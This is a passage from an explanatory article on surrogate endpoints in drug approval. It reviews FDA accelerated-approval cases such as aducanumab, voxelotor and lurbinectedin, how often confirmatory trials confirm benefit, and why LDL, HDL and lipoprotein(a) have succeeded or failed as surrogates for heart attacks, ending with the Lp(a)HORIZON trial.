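The size of the effect on the surrogate matters too. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack the muscle protein dystrophin, and key FDA staff thought restoring it to 10% of the normal level would be reasonably likely to help. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the drug eteplirsen restored less than 1%. The FDA approved it anyway in 2016, against the advice of its own scientific staff and an outside committee. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, the agency later approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate. In November 2025 the manufacturer, Sarepta, published confirmatory-trial results for two of them. After 96 weeks, treated patients were not significantly better at climbing stairs than patients on placebo.

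The confirmatory trial normally measures the true outcome. It can be a new trial, often in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, or a continuation of the trial that supported the approval. If it shows a benefit, the FDA grants full approval. The agency can withdraw a drug if the trial fails, the company does not pursue the trial diligently, other evidence shows the drug is unsafe or ineffective, or the company promotes it misleadingly.

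Until recently the FDA could do little about a slow company. In December 2022, Congress gave it several new powers:

- It can require the confirmatory trial to be underway before it approves the drug.
- It must set conditions for the trial by the date of approval, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date.
- Companies must report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year.
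- Withdrawal follows a shorter procedure. The agency gives notice and its reasons, takes public comments, and lets the company appeal in writing and meet the commissioner or a deputy before the final decision.

Conti (2024), in *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*, calls the expedited withdrawal process "anything but fast", though it was faster than the old procedure in the only case contested under it so far. Companies have fought withdrawal three times. The process took 11 months for bevacizumab and 30 months for Makena, a drug against premature birth, under the old procedure, and seven months for the myeloma drug Pepaxto under the new one.

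Under the FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a confirmatory trial counts as underway only if enrolment has begun, the completion date is realistic, and the company's progress makes timely completion likely. If the FDA thinks patients will be hard to recruit once the drug is on sale, it may require full enrolment before approval. This guidance was also a draft, and the FDA had not published a final version by May 2026, according to Anbil's *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* (2026).

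The FDA has since become more flexible about drugs for rare diseases. In September 2025 it granted accelerated approval to elamipretide for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder with fewer than 150 known living patients in the United States, on the basis of knee muscle strength. The agency had suggested this measure after rejecting the company's application for full approval. In February 2026 it issued draft guidance on using a "plausible mechanism" to develop individualised treatments, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Announces Draft Guidance for Industry Regarding Accelerated Approval*. On 14 October 2026 it announced a wider plan for more flexible reviews of rare disease drugs, which Jensen (2026), in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, describes as part of a continuing "reset" at the agency.

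### Bevacizumab in breast cancer

Bevacizumab (Avastin) blocks a signal that tumours use to grow blood vessels. The FDA granted it accelerated approval for metastatic breast cancer in February 2008. The surrogate was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. In a trial of 722 patients, adding bevacizumab to chemotherapy raised median progression-free survival from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Overall survival was 26.7 months with the drug and 25.2 without it, not a significant difference.

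None of the later trials found that patients lived longer. Two of them found that the drug delayed progression, by roughly one to three months instead of six, so Kaltenboeck and colleagues overstate the case when they write that these trials showed no benefit on progression-free survival. The drug also caused bleeding, high blood pressure and, occasionally, holes in the bowel. Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute the missing survival benefit to additional deaths from the treatment, which a scan of the tumour cannot show.

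The FDA proposed withdrawal in December 2010. The manufacturer, Genentech, appealed, and the agency held public hearings before it removed the breast cancer indication in November 2011. Many of the experts interviewed by Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite this as a case where the system worked. Doctors could prescribe the drug for breast cancer for almost four years, but the trials were finished and the agency acted on the results. Bevacizumab is still sold for other cancers, including colorectal cancer, where progression-free survival is a better guide to overall survival.

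### Aducanumab and brain amyloid

People with Alzheimer's disease have clumps of a protein called amyloid in their brains. Aducanumab (Aduhelm) is an antibody that clears them. Its manufacturer, Biogen, ran two identical trials with about 1,640 people in each, and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. With a few more months of data, the results of one trial favoured the drug, with high-dose patients declining 22% less than those on placebo, or 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, high-dose patients declined 2% more than those on placebo, although amyloid fell substantially in both trials.

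An FDA advisory committee voted against approval in November 2020. The agency then switched to the accelerated route and approved the drug in June 2021 because it reduced amyloid. Three committee members resigned after the approval. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the FDA's own statisticians had found no association between the change in amyloid and the trials' clinical results.

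A surrogate is useful when nobody has measured the true outcome yet. Biogen had already measured it in more than 3,000 people, and the results were too inconsistent for full approval. Approving the drug on amyloid instead meant setting aside better evidence in favour of worse, which is a more basic objection than the quality of the surrogate. The people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed named this kind of "salvage" as a sign that a drug is likely to disappoint.

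Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year. Medicare, the government insurance programme for older people, refused to pay for it outside clinical trials, and few patients took it. Biogen dropped the drug in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial before learning whether the drug helped patients.

Amyloid has a better record as a surrogate than this history suggests. Lecanemab, another antibody that clears amyloid, received accelerated approval in January 2023. In its confirmatory trial of 1,795 people, it slowed decline over 18 months by 27%, or 0.45 points on the same scale. The FDA granted full approval that July. Doctors still disagree about whether a patient would notice a difference that small.

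### Voxelotor and haemoglobin

In sickle cell disease, haemoglobin molecules stick together after they release their oxygen. This makes red cells bend, break and block small blood vessels, which causes anaemia, episodes of severe pain and strokes. Voxelotor (Oxbryta) makes haemoglobin hold on to oxygen more tightly, so fewer cells bend and break.

The FDA approved voxelotor for sickle cell disease in November 2019 after a trial of 274 patients. Haemoglobin rose by more than 1 gram per decilitre in 51% of those on the higher dose, compared with 7% on placebo. Patients on the drug had about 2.8 pain crises a year and those on placebo about 3.2, but the difference was not significant. Haemoglobin had already been a misleading surrogate in kidney disease, but the case for using it was stronger in sickle cell disease because the destruction of red cells is part of the disease.

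The confirmatory trial tested one surrogate against another. It measured the speed of blood flow in children's brain arteries, which predicts stroke, rather than how patients felt or how long they lived. The investigators also recorded deaths, and among 236 children, eight died on voxelotor and two on placebo. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so these deaths alone did not show that the drug raised the risk of death. More patients died in other studies, and the FDA reported that patients on the drug had more pain crises than those on placebo. Pfizer, which had bought voxelotor's developer, withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2024.

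Nobody has established why patients did worse. Several of the deaths involved infections such as malaria. Some researchers had worried from the start that blood that holds oxygen more tightly would deliver less of it to the brain and other organs. If they were right, the mechanism that raised the surrogate also caused the harm.

Three months after the withdrawal, the FDA's draft guidance listed a rise in haemoglobin of more than 1 gram per decilitre in sickle cell disease as an example of a reasonably likely surrogate, without mentioning voxelotor. The list describes surrogates the agency has used before, so it is not a promise to accept this one again, but a company looking for precedents could easily read it as one.

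### Lurbinectedin in small cell lung cancer

Small cell lung cancer usually responds to its first chemotherapy and then returns. In June 2020 the FDA granted accelerated approval to lurbinectedin (Zepzelca) for patients whose cancer had returned, based on a trial of 105 people with no control group. Tumours shrank substantially in 35% of them. Precision Medicine Online's *With new authorities FDA continuing to balance access uncertainty* points out that a trial like this can show that a drug acts on the cancer, because tumours seldom shrink on their own. But such a trial cannot show whether patients live longer, because the tumours may become resistant and grow back.

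The first randomised trial, of 613 patients, failed within six months of the approval. Patients on lurbinectedin plus another drug lived a median of 8.6 months, against 7.6 on standard chemotherapy, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial did not test the approved treatment, because it combined a lower dose of lurbinectedin with the other drug. Lurbinectedin stayed on sale while the company organised another trial.

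The second trial, LAGOON, randomly assigned 724 people to lurbinectedin alone, a lower dose of lurbinectedin with the chemotherapy drug irinotecan, or a standard chemotherapy chosen by the doctor (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*).

| LAGOON group | Patients | Median survival | Severe side effects from treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurbinectedin alone | 240 | 8.7 months | 35% |
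| Lurbinectedin and irinotecan | 242 | 10.9 months | 62.6% |
| Standard chemotherapy | 242 | 10.7 months | 64.4% |

Median survival was two months shorter on the approved treatment than on standard chemotherapy. The manufacturer, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, announced these figures in June 2026, and we can't tell from two medians how much of the gap is due to chance. The lower rate of side effects is a real advantage, and some patients might accept a slightly shorter life for it. But the FDA had approved the drug expecting a benefit that did not appear. With the company's agreement, it withdrew the indication on 30 September 2026, after lurbinectedin had been on the market for this use for more than six years.

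The drug does appear to help other patients. In October 2025 the FDA approved it in combination with atezolizumab as maintenance treatment for people whose cancer had not progressed after their first chemotherapy. That approval, which remains in place, was based on a separate randomised trial in which patients given the combination lived longer.

The FDA may have become more cautious about relying on tumour shrinkage in this disease. In September 2026, *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC* (Fidler, 2026) reported that two companies had withdrawn an application for another small cell lung cancer drug after the agency indicated that response rates were not enough for accelerated approval.

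### How often the later trial confirms a benefit

How many accelerated approvals have been confirmed depends heavily on what counts as confirmation. Friends of Cancer Research's *30 years of accelerated approval* and *Trends and postmarketing outcomes of accelerated approvals*, which covers 1992 to 2025, counted how many accelerated approvals the FDA had converted to full approval across all diseases. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 accelerated approvals for cancer from 2013 to 2017, all with at least five years of follow-up.

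| Analysis | Converted | Withdrawn | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of Cancer Research, 344 approvals | 54% | 13% | 32% |
| *Trends and postmarketing outcomes* | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| Liu and colleagues, 46 cancer approvals | 63% | 22% | 15% |

Liu and colleagues also found that the confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 approvals (43%). The FDA had converted 29 to full approval, so nine of those had no demonstrated benefit of either kind. Most such conversions rest on progression-free survival or tumour shrinkage, which are themselves surrogates.

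The 43% could understate how many of the drugs work. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that patients in the control group often receive the new drug once their cancer grows, which narrows any difference in survival. Some trials are also too small to detect a modest gain. But these problems leave it uncertain whether the remaining drugs work, and a patient could reasonably expect a clearer answer five years after approval.

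Failed drugs now leave the market sooner. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer drugs in which the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024, and the average time to full approval fell from 4.3 to 2.3 years. If these periods refer to the year of accelerated approval, part of the improvement isn't real, because a drug approved in 2022 that takes eight years to fail is not in the average yet. Liu and colleagues also found faster withdrawals, but they found that conversion to full approval had become slower. The number of cancer indications withdrawn by the FDA has clearly risen, from six between 1999 and 2021 to 25 since then.

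Confirmatory trials are still often late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 drugs with accelerated approval had incomplete confirmatory trials, 35 of them past their original completion date. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath 2026), a KFF Health News investigation, covers the broader category of studies that the FDA orders after approval, including safety studies of drugs with full approval. The version in Government Executive, *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, reports that hundreds of these studies are behind schedule.

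Hilzenrath's main example is Tavneos, which the FDA approved in 2021 for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, although some of the agency's experts thought the safety data too limited. The FDA ordered a safety study of 300 patients, which had enrolled only 21 by the autumn of 2025. Meanwhile, the agency had identified dozens of cases in which the drug had possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the risks the study was supposed to measure. Tavneos did not go through accelerated approval, but its approval also came with a promise to answer open questions later.

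### Arguments for and against

HIV drugs are the best argument for accelerated approval. Indinavir reached patients almost a year before a trial showed that it prevented deaths, at a time when AIDS was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. Among cancer drugs, imatinib turned chronic myeloid leukaemia into a disease that most patients live with, and Merck estimates that pembrolizumab, an immune therapy, reached patients about three years sooner than it would have under the ordinary rules. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022. That averages about three and a half months each, though surely some patients gained much more and many gained nothing.

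Faster approval may also affect which drugs get developed. The Institute for Progress describes a 2015 study that compared blood cancers, where 92% of approvals relied on surrogates, with solid tumours, where 53% did. Private research investment was 112% higher for blood cancers. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways, so surrogates may not explain the whole gap.

Critics reply that selling a drug undermines the trial that is supposed to test it. A company with an unapproved drug needs a good trial result to earn any revenue from it, but once the drug is on sale, the company already has that revenue and a bad result could end it. Patients also become harder to recruit, because someone with a fatal disease has little reason to accept a 50% chance of a placebo if a doctor can prescribe the drug.

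Requiring the trial to start before approval is meant to solve both problems. FDA cancer data reported in Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* suggest that it helps: conversion took an average of three years if the trial was already running at approval and 4.9 years if it started later. But companies weren't randomly assigned to start early, and those that did may have had more money or more confidence in the drug. The rule is also hard on small companies. The maker of elamipretide, for example, had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher that it would receive only upon approval.

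Critics also worry about patients who take the drug outside the trial. During a confirmatory trial, side effects often become clear before anyone knows whether the drug works. An independent board watches over the participants, as one did in CAST, and can stop the trial, but people who take the same drug on prescription have no such board.

How much these problems matter depends on how quickly failed drugs disappear, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that accelerated approval brings a drug to patients three years early. If it works, each patient gains six months of life. If it doesn't, each patient loses three months, through side effects or because they missed a better treatment, until the FDA withdraws it. For every patient who starts the drug in a typical year:

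gain if the drug works: 3 years × 6 months = 18 months

loss if it fails and withdrawal takes 9.5 years: 9.5 × 3 months = 28.5 months

loss if it fails and withdrawal takes 3.2 years: 3.2 × 3 months = 9.6 months

Early approval does more good than harm if 18p > loss × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. That requires p to be above 61% with slow withdrawal and above 35% with fast withdrawal. Liu's figure of 43% lies between the two, so with these invented gains and losses, the same drugs would do net harm if withdrawal were slow and net good if it were fast. A deadlier disease or a safer drug would lower both thresholds.

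The calculation assumes that the FDA acts on a failed trial, which it does not always do. In June 2023 it granted accelerated approval to Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In the confirmatory trial, treated boys gained 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and those on placebo gained 1.9, which was not a significant difference. According to Anbil, the agency granted full approval in June 2024 and extended the drug to boys who could no longer walk, over the objections of three review teams and two senior officials. It removed those boys from the label in November 2025, after two of them had died of liver failure. Withdrawing a drug that patients believe in is much harder than never approving it, and parents had campaigned for access to Elevidys throughout. Some of them saw a meaningful improvement in secondary measures, such as the time a boy took to stand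 up.

Defenders of the system compare it with the likely alternatives. One proposal is to approve drugs once they appear safe and let patients decide whether they work. Kaltenboeck and colleagues found that everyone they asked rejected this idea, partly because insurers might not pay for the drugs and companies would have little reason to find out whether they worked.

The other alternative is already widely used. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports on a study in the medical journal JAMA of two decades of approvals for adult cancer drugs. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on a surrogate. Regular approval does not automatically require a confirmatory trial, so for most of these uses the law never required anyone to check whether patients lived longer.

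## 1994 to 2026: cholesterol, HDL and lipoprotein(a) as surrogates for heart attacks

Cholesterol does not dissolve in blood, so it travels inside particles made of fat and protein. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) carries it to the tissues. Some LDL particles lodge in artery walls and build up fatty plaques, which can rupture and cause a heart attack. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) carries cholesterol back to the liver. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is an LDL-like particle with an extra protein attached.

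People with more LDL or Lp(a) have more heart attacks, and people with more HDL have fewer. All three therefore have an individual-level association with heart disease, and drug companies have spent billions of dollars trying to change each of them.

### Clofibrate and the first doubts

In 1965 the World Health Organization began a trial of clofibrate, an early cholesterol-lowering drug, in healthy middle-aged men in Edinburgh, Prague and Budapest. About 10,600 men with high cholesterol took either clofibrate or capsules of olive oil for an average of five years. Clofibrate reduced cholesterol by about 9% and non-fatal heart attacks by 25%.

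But after almost ten years of observation, there had been 25% more deaths in the clofibrate group than among the comparable men on olive oil. The extra deaths came from many causes, including diseases of the liver, gallbladder and intestines, and the excess did not continue after the men stopped taking the drug. Lower cholesterol had correctly predicted fewer heart attacks but could not predict clofibrate's other effects.

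Other early trials did little to settle whether lowering cholesterol reduced deaths overall. In the cholestyramine trial that Freedman's group later used to illustrate the proportion explained, 68 men died on the drug and 71 on placebo. By the late 1980s some researchers suspected that lowering cholesterol merely replaced deaths from heart disease with deaths from other causes.

### Statins and evolocumab

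The Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study, published in 1994, addressed this suspicion by counting deaths from any cause. Simvastatin is a statin, a drug that blocks an enzyme the liver uses to make cholesterol. The liver responds by making more LDL receptors, which remove LDL particles from the blood. The investigators randomly assigned 4,444 people with angina or a previous heart attack to simvastatin or placebo and followed them for a median of 5.4 years.

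Simvastatin lowered LDL cholesterol by 35%. There were 256 deaths on placebo and 182 on simvastatin, a relative risk of 0.70 (0.58 to 0.85). Deaths from non-cardiovascular causes were about equal, with 49 on placebo and 46 on simvastatin, so they did not offset the drug's benefit.

In 2010 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants. For each fall in LDL of 38.7 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), major vascular events fell by 22% and deaths from any cause by 10%. Larger falls in LDL went with larger benefits, which is the trial-level association that a surrogate needs. A 2016 analysis found nearly the same relation for other treatments that lead the liver to remove more LDL, including diet and ezetimibe, which blocks cholesterol absorption in the gut.

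The newest of these drugs work on PCSK9, a protein that destroys LDL receptors. One of them, evolocumab, is an antibody that blocks it. ACC's *VESALIUS-CV* summarises a trial, presented in November 2025, of 12,257 people with atherosclerosis (plaque in the arteries) or diabetes who had never had a heart attack or stroke. In a substudy, median LDL after 48 weeks was 45 mg/dL on evolocumab and 109 mg/dL on placebo. Over a median of 4.5 years, the drug reduced the combined rate of coronary death, heart attack and ischaemic stroke (caused by a blocked artery) by 25%. When the investigators also counted procedures to reopen arteries, the reduction was 19%.

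The statin figures allow a check on how well LDL predicted this result. Each fall of about 38 mg/dL should multiply risk by 0.78, and the gap between the groups was 64:

0.78^(64 ÷ 38) = 0.66

The LDL formula therefore predicted about 34% fewer events. The statin analysis also counted procedures to reopen arteries, so the fairest comparison is with the 19% reduction, which is a little over half of what the formula predicted. The formula got the direction of the effect right but overestimated its size. An earlier trial of evolocumab in 27,564 patients had a similar shortfall. Part of the reason may be that statins reduce risk less in their first year than later, and the gap in LDL between the groups may also have narrowed as some patients stopped the injections.

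Fewer people died on evolocumab than on placebo. The investigators had agreed to test outcomes in a fixed order and stop at the first non-significant one, so they could not declare this difference significant. The difference probably reflected a real effect, according to an accompanying editorial quoted by the ACC.

### Raising HDL

In American cohort studies of the 1970s and 1980s, each extra 1 mg/dL of HDL was associated with 2% to 3% less heart disease. There was also a biological reason to try raising HDL with a drug, since this might help clear cholesterol out of the artery wall.

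Torcetrapib raised HDL more than any drug before it. It blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL and similar particles. In the ILLUMINATE trial, Pfizer gave 15,067 high-risk patients a statin with or without torcetrapib. After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL had risen by 72% and their LDL had fallen by 25%. The safety board had the trial stopped in December 2006 because 93 people had died on torcetrapib and 59 on the statin alone, a hazard ratio of 1.58 (1.14 to 2.19).

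Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 points. It stimulates the adrenal glands to release aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt. This effect is independent of CETP, which makes torcetrapib a diagram D drug in Fleming and DeMets's scheme. The rise in blood pressure probably does not account for all the harm. Based on pooled blood pressure trials, a rise of 5.4 points should cause about 10% more cardiovascular events, and the fall in LDL should have more than offset that increase, but events rose by 25%. Some of the excess deaths were from cancer and infections, and nobody has explained those deaths.

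Supporters of HDL could reasonably say that ILLUMINATE had tested a toxic drug. Later trials tested others:

| Drug and year of report | Patients | Change in HDL | Change in LDL | Relative risk of major cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, 2007 | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib, 2012 | 15,871 | about +30% | almost none | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.16) |
| Niacin with laropiprant, 2014 | 25,673 | about +14% | about −16% | 0.96 (0.90 to 1.03) |
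| Evacetrapib, 2017 | 12,092 | +133% | −31% | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Anacetrapib, 2017 | 30,449 | +104% | −17% | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) |

Dalcetrapib, a weaker CETP blocker, gives the cleanest test of HDL as a surrogate because it raised HDL and changed little else, with blood pressure rising by only 0.6 points. Patients who had recently had a heart attack or unstable angina gained nothing from the drug over two and a half years.

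Niacin, a B vitamin that doctors had prescribed in large doses for decades, raises HDL and lowers LDL. A trial of 3,414 patients stopped in 2011 for lack of benefit (hazard ratio 1.02, 0.87 to 1.21). It was a weak test, because HDL was only about 4 mg/dL higher on niacin than on placebo. The larger trial in the table, which paired niacin with a drug to reduce flushing, raised HDL by 6 mg/dL. If each mg/dL reduced events by 2%, there should have been about 12% fewer events, even without counting the effect of lower LDL. The confidence interval rules out a reduction that large. Niacin also caused more diabetes, bleeding and infections.

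Anacetrapib prevented some heart attacks, but probably not by raising HDL. The drug raised HDL by 43 mg/dL. If each 1 mg/dL cut the remaining risk by 2%, there would have been 58% fewer events, but the actual reduction was 9%. The drug also lowered the cholesterol in all the other particles by about 17 mg/dL, which corresponds to a reduction of about 10% under the statin formula.

### Inherited differences as a natural experiment

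By the time dalcetrapib failed, geneticists could test whether a marker affects disease without giving anyone a drug. The method, called Mendelian randomisation, relies on the fact that a child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random. If one version of a gene raises HDL slightly, geneticists can compare rates of heart disease between people who inherited it and people who didn't. The two groups should be alike on average in diet, income and smoking, just as the arms of a randomised trial are.

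The estimate is a ratio:

effect of the marker = difference in disease between carriers and non-carriers ÷ difference in the marker between them

This is the same arithmetic as Buyse and Molenberghs's relative effect, with a gene variant in place of the drug. The ratio measures the marker's effect on the disease only if the variant changes the marker, is not more common among people at higher risk for other reasons (such as ancestry), and affects the disease only through the marker. The last condition, which can fail when a gene has several functions, is close to the independence that Prentice required of a treatment and is just as hard to prove.

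In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues applied the method to HDL. About one person in forty carries a variant of a gene called *LIPG* that raises HDL by 5.5 mg/dL and does not change LDL. If HDL protected against heart attacks as much as the cohort studies suggested, carriers would have had 13% fewer of them. But carriers were just as common among 20,913 people who had had a heart attack as among 95,407 who had not (odds ratio 0.99, 0.88 to 1.11). Variants that raised LDL did increase the risk. High HDL seems to be mostly a sign of good health, or of low levels of harmful fats. The genetic result matched the drug trials, and if it had come ten years earlier, those trials might not have been run on tens of thousands of volunteers.

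Genetic studies had already linked PCSK9 to heart disease. In an American study published in 2006, white participants with a variant that weakens the protein had LDL about 21 mg/dL lower than those without it, and 47% less heart disease. By the statin formula, a drug that lowered LDL by the same amount would cut events by only about 13%. The usual explanation is that carriers have had lower LDL since birth, while patients typically start a statin after decades of damage. Researchers therefore have to reduce a genetic estimate before using it to forecast a drug's effect, and for a new marker nobody knows by how much.

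### Why Lp(a) looked causal

Lp(a) seemed ideal for this method. According to epocrates' *First major trial of Lp(a) lowering fails to cut CV events* (2026), about 90% of the variation in Lp(a) levels is genetic, roughly one person in five has a high level, and diet and exercise make little difference. Most of the variation comes from a single gene, *LPA*, which encodes the particle's extra protein. Because the gene isn't known to do much else, it was plausible that its variants affected the heart only through Lp(a).

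In 2009 Robert Clarke and colleagues identified two common variants in *LPA* that raise the level of lipoprotein(a). People with one copy of either variant had 51% higher odds of coronary disease than people with none, and people with two or more copies had about two and a half times the odds. Later studies repeatedly confirmed the association. Lipoprotein(a) therefore had much better support as a surrogate than HDL had ever had, or than the suppression of irregular heartbeats had in the 1980s.

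Drugs that lowered Lp(a) came next. Pelacarsen, from Novartis, is a short strand of synthetic genetic material that enters the liver and binds to the messenger RNA for the extra protein, so that cells make less of it. In an early study of 286 patients with heart disease, it lowered Lp(a) by up to 80%. Other drugs lowered it even more. O'Donoghue, Rosenson and colleagues (2022) reported on a rival drug, olpasiran, in *Small Interfering RNA to Reduce Lipoprotein(a) in Cardiovascular Disease*, but cautioned that longer and larger trials would have to determine the effect on disease.

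### Lp(a)HORIZON

The first such trial was Lp(a)HORIZON, whose full results appeared on 7 November 2026 in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and at the American Heart Association's annual meeting. *Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events* (Campbell, 2026) describes the trial in detail. Between December 2019 and July 2022, investigators in 42 countries randomly assigned 8,350 people to a monthly injection of pelacarsen or placebo, and the main analysis covers 8,322 of them. All had an Lp(a) level of at least 70 mg/dL and had already had a heart attack, an ischaemic stroke or symptoms from blocked leg arteries.

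Their average age was about 60. They were well treated in other respects, with more than three-quarters taking a high-intensity statin and a median LDL of 65 mg/dL.

The main outcome was cardiovascular death, non-fatal heart attack, non-fatal ischaemic stroke or an urgent procedure to reopen a heart artery. The trial was to run until 993 people had had one of these events. That is more than the 844 needed for 90% power, according to the events formula from the diabetes trials with a 20% reduction in place of the margin.

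Lp(a) fell by 78.4% on pelacarsen after a year and by 3.2% on placebo. After a median of 4.7 years, the results were:

| Outcome | Pelacarsen | Placebo | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | 12.3% (511 of 4,157) | 12.1% (503 of 4,165) | 1.02 (0.90 to 1.15) |
| Main outcome, in patients with Lp(a) of at least 90 mg/dL | not given | not given | 1.00 (0.87 to 1.15) |
| Three-part outcome | 10.2% | 10.1% | 1.01 (0.88 to 1.16) |
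| Death from any cause | 5.7% | 5.9% | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.17) |

None of the subgroups named in advance showed a difference either. The drug caused flu-like reactions in 32% of patients (6% on placebo) and anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, in 19 people, none of whom died. Serious adverse events overall were slightly less common on pelacarsen than on placebo.

Schwitzer (2026), in *What we can learn from “slam dunk” trials that failed*, collected cardiologists' astonished reactions from the press, including "I am flabbergasted", and compared the result with CAST. The comparison is only partly fair because pelacarsen did not kill people, but expectations had been similar. Stein (2026), in *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly*, reports that doctors had expected the drug to save lives.

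### Four explanations

**The treatment may have come too late in the disease.** The investigators suggest that a few years of lower Lp(a) may not bring the benefit of a lifetime of it. Almudena Castro, a Madrid cardiologist interviewed in SMC España's *Presentan los resultados fallidos del primer ensayo clínico* (2026), also favours this explanation. She distinguishes between being born with high Lp(a) and lowering it at 60, when the plaques have already formed. This is plausible, but the patients in the Scandinavian trial were about the same age with equally established disease, and lowering their LDL saved lives within five years. If timing explains the result, Lp(a) must do its damage earlier than LDL, or less reversibly. Kausik Ray, a lipid specialist at Imperial College London, suggests in an interview with Campbell (2026), *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik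 Ray*, that Lp(a) may affect how stable a plaque is, whereas LDL affects how much plaque there is. He also wonders whether lowering Lp(a) helps only people whose other risk factors are uncontrolled. Most patients in the Lp(a) trial had theirs under control.

**Too small a reduction in Lp(a) does not easily explain the result of Lp(a)HORIZON.** An earlier model cited by epocrates estimated that lowering Lp(a) by 50 mg/dL for five years would cut events by 20% in patients like these, although the reduction needed could be anywhere from 27 to 138 mg/dL. In the trial, the median fell from 236 to 64 nanomoles per litre, a drop of roughly 80 mg/dL. That should have prevented about 30% of events by the model's central estimate and about 12% by its most pessimistic one, but the trial's confidence interval allows at most 10%. The average reduction over the whole trial was smaller than 80 mg/dL, because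 35% of the pelacarsen group stopped treatment early (18% on placebo). If they stopped halfway through on average, the pessimistic estimate drops to about 10%, just inside the interval. A small benefit is therefore possible, but not the one the trial was designed to find. A drug that lowered Lp(a) by 90% would take the same patients to 24 nanomoles per litre, a reduction only about a quarter larger, and it is hard to see why the extra 40 nanomoles per litre would matter if the first 172 did not.

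Pelacarsen itself might have some hidden harm that cancels its benefit, as Fleming imagined for a diabetes drug. The harm would have to match the benefit closely, both in the whole group and in the patients with the highest lipoprotein(a) levels, without showing up in deaths or serious adverse events. This looks like the least likely of the four explanations, though only testing a different drug can rule it out.

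**Researchers may have misread the genetics.** The *LPA* variants might affect the heart by some route other than the level of Lp(a) in the blood, so lowering that level would never have helped. Alternatively, the genetic studies were right about lifelong exposure, but researchers were wrong to infer anything about treatment from them. This second explanation amounts to saying that treatment came too late. Steven Nissen, the trial's senior author, told the American Heart Association that the result does not make Lp(a) irrelevant, and Ray still considers it a cause of heart disease. They may be right, since the trial did not test what first causes the disease. But even if Lp(a) is a cause, it is no use as a surrogate in patients who have already had a heart attack if lowering it then does not help them.

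Several trials now running should narrow this down:

- Olpasiran, which destroys the same messenger RNA by a different mechanism and lowers Lp(a) by more than 90%, is in a trial of people who have had a heart attack or a procedure to reopen a heart artery, with levels of at least 200 nanomoles per litre. Its main results are due in 2028. Amgen, its maker, has also begun a trial in people who have not yet had a major event.
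- Lepodisiran, a similar drug from Lilly, is in a trial that includes people at risk of a first event, due in 2029.
- Muvalaplin, a pill that lowers Lp(a) by about 85%, is also in an outcomes trial.

If olpasiran works in patients who already have heart disease, either pelacarsen was at fault or lipoprotein(a) has to fall further, and the trial would not show which. If olpasiran fails in those patients but the prevention trials succeed, the natural explanation is that treatment came too late. But people who have never had a heart attack are also less likely to take a statin, and Castro points out that their higher cholesterol might explain the different result. If every trial fails, including those in healthy people, few cardiologists will keep defending the standard interpretation of the genetics.

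A doctor can still use Lp(a) to decide who needs more intensive statin treatment. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) recommends that everyone have it measured.

### Which drugs and which patients

LDL is among the best surrogates in medicine, but only for certain drugs. Torcetrapib lowered it by 25% and increased deaths. In the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of 16,608 women after menopause, oestrogen with progestin lowered LDL by about 13% and raised HDL by about 7%. Yet the women on hormones had 24% more heart attacks and coronary deaths than those on placebo (hazard ratio 1.24, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.54). The link between lower LDL and fewer heart attacks found in the statin trials holds best for treatments that make the liver take up more LDL and do little else.

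In July 2026 the FDA relied on this relation when it approved enlicitide, the first PCSK9 inhibitor in pill form. In two trials with 3,207 adults, it lowered LDL by 56% and 59%, but nobody yet knows whether it prevents heart attacks. In his interview with Campbell, Ray defends the approval by arguing that drugs that lower LDL by five different pathways have reduced cardiovascular events, and that enlicitide acts on the same protein as antibodies that have already done so. This is about as strong as an argument from a surrogate gets, but enlicitide could still have a side effect of its own, as torcetrapib did, that only a large trial would reveal.

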